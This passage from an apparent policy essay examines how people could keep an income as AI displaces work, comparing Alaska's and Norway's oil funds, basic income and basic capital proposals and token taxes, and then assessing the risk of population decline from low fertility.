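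Carvalho's remedies include choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials, so that ordinary citizens could hold office without money or contacts. This could protect a legislature from lobbying, but it would not help if the people who controlled the machines ignored the legislature.

### How owners could keep one another paying

Trammell and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in June 2026, argue that this kind of pessimism may be too fatalistic. Developed countries already make large transfers to the old, the disabled and the destitute, and no law of nature says these have to end. Trammell and Ho describe the arrangement as an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. It works in three steps:

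1. A rich person pays tax because the legal system would otherwise take the money by force.
2. The legal system can do this because other rich people's taxes help to pay for it.
3. Those people keep paying because they would face the same punishment if they stopped.

Poor people who receive support don't have to threaten anyone. Owners punish cheats to protect a system they all value, and that support is part of the system.

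A small calculation shows when this would work. Suppose each owner gains g a year from the cooperation of the others, including secure property and enforceable contracts, and pays t a year in tax for transfers. An owner who refuses to pay keeps the whole of g this year but loses it in every later year. If δ is the value an owner puts on next year's income relative to this year's, paying is the better choice when

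t ≤ δg

With g at 30 and δ at 0.95, owners would pay up to 28.5 a year.

The same owners could cooperate with t set to zero, and they would all be richer. The equilibrium therefore shows only that transfers could continue. Trammell and Ho recognise this weakness in a philanthropic version without any government, in which robot owners make annual gifts as a condition of dealing with one another. A shock, or a new agreement among the wealthy, could end the gifts. They know of nobody who proposes relying on such an arrangement.

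The tax version is more secure because recipients can vote, which stops owners from rewriting the rules by themselves. If elections stopped mattering, the tax version would have much the same weakness as the philanthropic one. The number of owners also matters, because five companies that owned most of the world's robots could secretly agree on a change in one meeting, which millions of taxpayers would find hard to do.

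The equilibrium could also break down if owners stopped needing one another. If robots made an estate nearly self-sufficient, g might fall from 30 to 8. Its owner would then refuse a tax of 10, because paying more than 7.6 would not be worthwhile. Other owners could still force the owner to pay, unless the owner's machines could defeat theirs. A race for land or computing power could have a similar effect by lowering δ, because money today would become much more valuable than money next year. If one country taxed its owners heavily, they might move to another.

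### The Alaskan and Norwegian funds

Alaska has shared oil money with its residents since 1982. A 1976 constitutional amendment requires the state to save part of its oil royalties in the Alaska Permanent Fund. Lawmakers can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. The fund held $83 billion in September 2025 and paid for 50 to 60 per cent of state operations, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

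Alaska residents also receive an annual dividend, which in 2025 was $1,000 each for more than 600,000 people, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025). That is $2.74 a day, less than the World Bank's estimate of the cost of a healthy diet, and prices in Alaska are high. The dividend is extra spending money for some Alaskans, but Fortune (2025) calls it a vital supplement for others.

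A formula based on the Alaska Permanent Fund's earnings set the dividend until 2016. That year, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the money. Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend had to compete for funds like any other spending. The legislature has set the amount in budget negotiations since then, as Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024) explains. The governor proposed about $3,900 for 2025, but the payment was $1,000, the smallest ever after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

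The $1,000 dividend that lawmakers chose cost $685 million. A $3,900 dividend would have cost about $2.7 billion, more than the state's education and health departments combined. Alaska has no state income tax, and the smaller dividend spared high earners from paying one. A dividend cut takes the same amount from everyone, which hurts the poor most.

Votes still give Alaskans some influence over the dividend. The Juneau Empire reports that since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years. Alaska's experience suggests that a universal payment can last for decades in a democracy, but that a legal formula does not protect its size when other groups want the money.

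Norway's Government Pension Fund Global benefits Norwegians through public services such as hospitals, schools and pensions, not personal dividends. The state puts its oil and gas income into the fund, which the central bank invests in foreign shares, bonds and property. Parliament then transfers money to the ordinary budget, under a guideline that limits spending over time to the fund's expected real return of about 3 per cent a year. The fund was worth a little over $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or about $375,000 per Norwegian, and 3 per cent of that is about $11,000 each a year. The transfers cover about a quarter of public spending.

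The Norwegian fund is a better model for supporting people permanently, because the state saved much more per person and spends only the expected return. But a Norwegian can't sell a share of the fund or take it abroad. Citizens in both places control the capital only through politicians, so both funds depend on working elections.

### How much control each proposal gives people

The table compares plans for sharing the income from AI. It builds on Trammell and Ho's ranking by control. It places basic services beside basic income because both leave the capital with others.

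| Proposal | What people receive | What they control | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash | Their spending and their votes | The government cuts or stops payments |
| Universal basic services | Free food, housing, care and transport | Their votes | The government lets services decay |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or services from state-owned capital | Their votes, while the state votes as a shareholder | The government keeps or spends the money |
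| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Dividends and shareholder votes | They sell, other owners dilute them or a state expropriates them |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and a means of shutting machines down | The machines themselves | Somebody disables the switches |

Kill switches would let citizens stop a data centre or factory, much as workers can by striking. In Mohseni's bargaining model, they would raise γ, the damage people can do if bargaining breaks down. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea sounds cartoonish and that a badly designed version would put critical infrastructure at immense risk. Criminals might seize the switches, and machines clever enough to run the economy might find ways around them.

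Trammell and Ho consider why a government should buy shares for people instead of letting them buy their own with a basic income. One reason is that many people would save too little, perhaps because they were used to relying on wages. Another is that widely spread ownership protects everyone from domination by a few owners. A large public fund could also invest in private companies that are closed to small savers, which would help because index funds miss new firms.

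Governments that handed out shares would have to decide whether people could sell them. When the United States let Native Americans sell their allotted land, many sold it because they needed money. A ban on sales would prevent that, but it would also stop people from moving their savings out of a failing company.

The best-known proposals from company leaders are vague about who would have control. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that people own a share of the productivity AI creates, while Elon Musk favours a government-funded "universal high income". Altman's idea is closer to basic capital, and Musk's is a larger basic income. Mureithi warns that companies could use such payments to win public acceptance while a few people keep ownership.

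A trial that Mureithi describes gave about 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. They worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week than a comparison group, and more than half of their additional spending went on essentials such as food and housing. Their physical health did not significantly improve. The same payment to every American would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, or 13 per cent of national income. Participants received the extra cash for a few years while they could still find work, which is very different from depending on a payment for life.

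The United States has already adopted a small form of universal capital. A 2025 law gives children born from 2025 to 2028 an investment account with $1,000 from the government, which they generally can't withdraw until they are adults. At 5 per cent a year after inflation, $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years, but it would take about 75 years to reach the $39,000 whose returns could pay for a healthy diet.

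### Taxing AI where people use it

Any of these schemes needs money, and taxes on wages would bring in less as labour's share of income fell. Irwin, Wu and Barez quote a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent when capital receives 40 per cent of income, but only 5 per cent when capital receives 95 per cent.

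Irwin, Wu and Barez suggest taxing tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process and that companies already charge for. A 10 per cent tax would add 10 cents to each dollar of AI use. Cloud companies would check how many tokens an AI provider had sold and report the tax due. If they could not verify the count, they would apply an average rate for that kind of model or inspect the system more closely.

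Irwin, Wu and Barez would apply the tax only to final services, to avoid discouraging investment. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore not pay it on that use. They also designed the tax for a period when people are still the main consumers. It would raise little if machines mostly served other machines, which is when people would need the money most.

### Countries that own no AI companies

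National schemes would leave out most of the world's people if AI profits went mainly to the United States and China. Carvalho expects other governments to lose income tax revenue as jobs disappear and to struggle to replace it. An AI company can place its patents and software in a tax haven, charge its local branch for using them and report almost no profit where its customers live. A government that objects may fear losing access to the AI its economy runs on. Some poor countries own minerals that AI companies need, but many have little else to bargain with.

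A token tax would help because a country could tax its people's use of an American model even if the company and its computers were abroad. But the revenue depends on how much people can spend. At a rate of 10 per cent, each person would have to buy $15,600 of AI services a year for the tax to pay for one healthy diet. People without earnings could not spend that much. Irwin, Wu and Barez also worry that countries with leading AI companies might block such taxes.

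Carvalho wants democracies outside the United States to build their own AI systems. France, India, Japan and Denmark have all begun such projects. This would be much easier if advanced AI were cheap, as the Chinese company DeepSeek's models suggested in early 2025. Cheap AI would benefit more countries, although the owners of land, energy and robots within each country might still keep most of the profits.

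Governments could also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's fund does. Norway could afford this because it had oil. Giving each of Nigeria's 230 million people $39,000 of capital would take about $9 trillion, roughly 30 times what the country produces in a year. If shares rose tenfold with the AI economy, $900 billion invested beforehand would be enough, but that is still about three years of Nigeria's output.

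Foreign shares also depend on foreign law. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its reserves. Few countries would provoke such a response, but the freeze showed that a state can cut foreign owners off from assets held there. Citizens of a country with AI companies might be able to vote against losing their share, but people elsewhere would have no vote there and would depend on treaties, their own government's bargaining power or foreign aid, which donors have recently cut.

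## Population decline through falling birth rates

A population can die out even if everyone is well fed, if women keep having fewer than about 2.1 children each on average. That is the number needed to replace both parents and make up for children who die young. Fertility is already below that level in most countries, even though employers still need workers, so low birth rates do not depend on AI or a loss of leverage. But they could bring about the last step in the scenario, deaths exceeding births for generations, even if people kept their property and still received transfers. Losing their economic roles could speed up the decline if it led people to have even fewer children.

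### How fast low fertility shrinks a population

At a total fertility rate of 1.2, each generation is 1.2 ÷ 2.1, or about 57 per cent, as large as the last. If F is the fertility rate and P the starting population, the population after n generations is

P × (F / 2.1)^n

If each generation lasts 30 years, the population would fall from 8.2 billion to about half a billion in 150 years. The table gives results for other fertility rates, the lowest of which is Singapore's in 2025.

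| Fertility rate | Fall per year | Population after 150 years | Time until 1 million people remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5% | 3.8 billion | About 1,750 years |
| 1.5 | 1.1% | 1.5 billion | About 800 years |
| 1.2 | 1.9% | 0.5 billion | About 480 years |
| 0.87 | 2.9% | 0.1 billion | About 310 years |

The formula leaves out the delay before decline begins. After decades of growth, the world has many young people who haven't had children yet, so its population can keep rising for 30 years or more after fertility drops below replacement. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, calculate that even if all births had stopped in 2024, 4.5 billion people would still be alive in 2064.

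A fertility rate of 1.2 would shrink the world's population by about 1.9 per cent a year. For hunger or disease to match that while births stayed at today's level of about 132 million a year, annual deaths would have to rise from about 62 million to about 285 million. Over 150 years, the same decline would take about 27 famines, each killing a tenth of the population, with no recovery between them. The Native Hawaiian population fell about this fast between 1832 and 1900, but it was suffering repeated epidemics.

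Births usually surge after a famine, but no similar surge has followed long periods of low fertility. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) looked at how many children women born in the same year had over their lifetimes. Where that number has fallen to a low level, it has not risen again.

### What demographers expect

World fertility was 2.3 children per woman in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024). In its latest full projections, from 2024, the UN expects the population to grow to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, as Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024) reports.

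The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect the decline to come much sooner. They think world fertility has probably already fallen below replacement, which they put at 2.2 births per woman worldwide because more children die young in poor countries. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that the two economists expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Part of their evidence is that 37 countries recorded 9.3 per cent fewer births than the UN had projected. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026), which uses machine learning to project birth rates to 2038, also forecasts that very low fertility will spread, with only a modest recovery where it is already lowest.

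Swanson and Tayman's most extreme result is much less believable. They project 2.8 billion people in 2124 and extinction by 2394 if the number of young children per adult of childbearing age keeps falling by 7.5 per cent every five years, as it did between 2019 and 2024. After a century of such falls, women would average about 0.5 children, and after two centuries about 0.1. No large population has come close to that, and five years of data cannot show that the fall would continue for centuries.

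None of these projections includes the loss of work to AI as a cause. Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, suggests that fertility is falling because modern life has made it easy to have no children and hard to have a third. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick offer this as a conjecture, after concluding that income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and urbanisation can't explain the pattern.

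### When men's jobs disappear

Some of the best evidence on how job losses affect births comes from American manufacturing. In *When Work Disappears*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019) compared 722 local labour markets as imports from China grew between 1990 and 2014. Areas that had specialised in goods China came to export, such as furniture, were more exposed to the competition. Because a local slump could also reduce births for reasons unrelated to trade, they predicted each area's exposure from China's exports to eight other rich countries.

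Roughly an average decade's rise in import competition cut annual births by 1.5 per 1,000 women aged 20 to 39, or about 2 per cent. It also lowered the share of young women who were married by about 1 percentage point.

The effect depended on whose jobs were at risk. Autor and colleagues divided the rise in competition into M, the part that fell on men's jobs, and F, the part that fell on women's. Their estimate is

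change in births per 1,000 women = −4.65 × M + 2.01 × F

Births dropped by 4.65, or about 5 per cent, if a whole unit fell on men's jobs, but rose by about 2 per cent if it fell on women's jobs. One explanation is that a woman who earns less gives up less pay to have a child, whereas a man who earns less becomes a less attractive husband. Job losses also left fewer suitable partners because more young men died, moved away or were neither working nor studying.

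AI could take work from both sexes. For one unit split equally between men's and women's jobs, the formula gives a fall of 1.3 births per 1,000 women, or 1.5 per cent. But nobody can safely extend the formula to the loss of all work, because each unit reduced young men's employment by only about 1.5 percentage points, and men who lost jobs could move to places that still had work.

Autor and colleagues could not tell whether births fell because men had become poorer or because their earnings had fallen relative to women's. If men's poverty was the cause, mass unemployment could reduce births sharply unless the unemployed had another income. If relative earnings mattered more, births might fall much less when everyone lost their jobs together.

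### Secure money and births

Researchers can use lotteries to test how receiving money without working for it affects the number of children people have. In *Fortunate Families*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026) compared Swedish players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. For every million kronor they won (about $140,000), men had 0.056 more children over the next ten years, a rise of 13.6 per cent. Women also had slightly more children, but the difference was not statistically significant.

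Marriage explains perhaps 20 to 40 per cent of the effect on men. Unmarried men who won a million kronor were 4.7 percentage points more likely to marry within five years, and the increase was concentrated among those with below-average incomes. A universal payment might do less, because it would not make a man richer relative to other men, as a lottery win does.

Cesarini and colleagues also combined their results with earlier lottery studies and found strong evidence that unearned wealth raises fertility. But the effect is small compared with the rise needed to reach replacement level. A 13.6 per cent rise would lift a fertility rate of 1.2 to about 1.36, while reaching 2.1 would take a 75 per cent rise. In the Swedish data, there was one additional child for about every $2.5 million in prizes won by men.

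Alaska's annual dividend from its oil fund is closer to a basic income. In *Economic Incentives Surrounding Fertility*, Yonzan, Timilsina and Kelly compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states, a method called synthetic control. From 1982, when payments began, to 1988, Alaska had about 11 more births a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 (13 per cent more) than the comparison predicted.

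Babies also receive Alaska's dividend, so parents may have responded to the extra payment rather than to greater security. Alaska also had an oil boom during part of this period, and comparing it with a mixture of other states may not fully account for the boom's effects.

Cowan and Douds (2022), in *Examining the Effects of a Universal Cash Transfer on Fertility*, avoided some of these problems by using year-to-year changes in Alaska's dividend. They predicted 86.5 births per 1,000 women after two average payments and 80.0 after two of the smallest, a difference of 8 per cent. The increase came within two years, and was largest for first births and greater among disadvantaged people. But some women may have had children sooner rather than had more of them. Geruso and Spears warn that policies meant to raise births can greatly change annual figures while barely changing how many children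 women eventually have. Alaska still pays the dividend, but its fertility has since fallen below replacement.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *COVID-19 emergency cash transfer and pregnancy in Brazil* reports that a trial in Zambia found no significant effect on fertility from giving families with children cash that did not depend on having more. In Argentina, a programme that paid poor households for each child raised births among those that already had a child. Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood in its 2026 budget year, according to Aris, or more than S$230,000 per birth, though much of it presumably supports older children. The country's fertility rate fell from 0.97 in 2024 to 0.87 in 2025.

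People in Singapore, however, have much less spare time than people without work would have. Saudi citizens come somewhat closer to having secure incomes that do not depend on productive work. Fertility in Saudi Arabia fell from about 7 births per woman in 1980 to about 2.3 in recent years, as education and city life spread. Living on oil money did not prevent this steep fall, but it has not pushed fertility as low as in Singapore, and the rate is still slightly above replacement.

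### AI companions

AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or romantic partners, could reduce births if people chose them over human relationships. In a 2025 survey by the American charity Common Sense Media, 72 per cent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had used an AI companion at least once, though most of these users were not looking for a romantic partner.

In a trial published in 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 adults use a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and to socialise less with other people by the end. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

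There is little evidence yet on how AI companions affect lifetime births. The teenagers in the 2025 survey will not finish having children until the 2050s, and fertility had been falling for decades before these products existed. If companions kept a tenth of people from having children they would otherwise have had, a fertility rate of 1.5 would drop to 1.35. AI could also raise births, for example by introducing compatible people or making childcare much cheaper.

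AI companions would probably affect births mainly by keeping people single and childless, but childlessness is only part of the reason fertility is low. Geruso and Spears found that it explains 38 per cent of the fall in lifetime births in the rich countries they studied. In many populations, even women who have children average too few to replace the population.

### When missing births count as neglect

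A fall in births results from neglect if people would have had more children had they been able to get housing, childcare or a secure income, and others could easily have provided these things. A population may also shrink without neglect because people prefer smaller families.

Obstacles and choice can both keep births below replacement in the same country. If women want 1.8 children on average but have 1.2, they fall 0.9 short of the replacement level of 2.1, with 0.6 of the gap due to obstacles and 0.3 to choice. Removing every obstacle would slow the decline from 1.9 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent.

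The United Nations Population Fund surveyed people in 14 countries for its 2025 report *The Real Fertility Crisis*. Thirty-nine per cent said that money had limited, or would limit, the size of their family, and about a fifth cited unemployment or insecure work. People may overstate such reasons, and the lottery results suggest that money alone would close only part of the gap.

A fall in births caused by a loss of hope is harder to classify. People who expect their children to have no useful role may stop wanting children, and a survey would then record their childlessness as a free choice. Whether this is neglect depends partly on whether their society could have offered those children a good life but didn't.

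Governments that no longer needed future workers or taxpayers would also have less reason to subsidise childcare and parental leave. If they paid everyone an allowance, each birth would add to their costs. They could then save money by letting support for parents shrink, without forbidding anyone to have children.

### Could high-fertility groups reverse the fall?

Some groups have many children even in rich countries, and their share of the population grows as other groups shrink. The Amish, a Christian group in North America that limits its use of modern technology, number about 400,000 and double roughly every 20 years. Galiani and Sosa, in *Composition Beats Collapse*, simulate how parents pass their religion and family habits to their children. They conclude that extinction is unlikely even if fertility stays below replacement in every country, because high-fertility groups whose children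 mostly stay in the group eventually make the total population grow.

As an illustration, suppose a group of 10 million people grows by half each generation while the other 8.19 billion have a fertility rate of 1.2. The group could prevent extinction, but the world's population would still fall by 96 per cent, to about 330 million, over seven generations (210 years) before beginning to rise.

Critics reply that large families are not enough if children leave. Ignoring converts, a group grows only if

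r × F / 2.1 > 1,

where r is the share of children who remain and keep its habits. A group whose women average three children grows by 14 per cent per generation if 80 per cent of them stay, but shrinks by 14 per cent if only 60 per cent do. Its fertility may also fall. Aris reports that the steepest recent declines have been in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, who projections had assumed would keep the world average up.

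Some researchers think genes and family upbringing will raise fertility, because people from large families tend to have more children themselves. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition* reports a projection that includes this effect and gives North America 650 million people in 2100, 150 million more than without the effect. The researchers who made the projection concede that social change can work much faster than evolution and could cancel the effect.

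AI could make it easier for such groups to keep their children, since young people who left could no longer count on finding a job. But large families also divide their property among more heirs. If a couple has six children, each inherits a third as much as each parent had. The property's value would have to grow by about 3.7 per cent a year after inflation for the children to be as well off as their parents. The Amish can earn money by farming, building and making furniture, but if machines did all of that more cheaply, a growing community would need other people's support or much more land.
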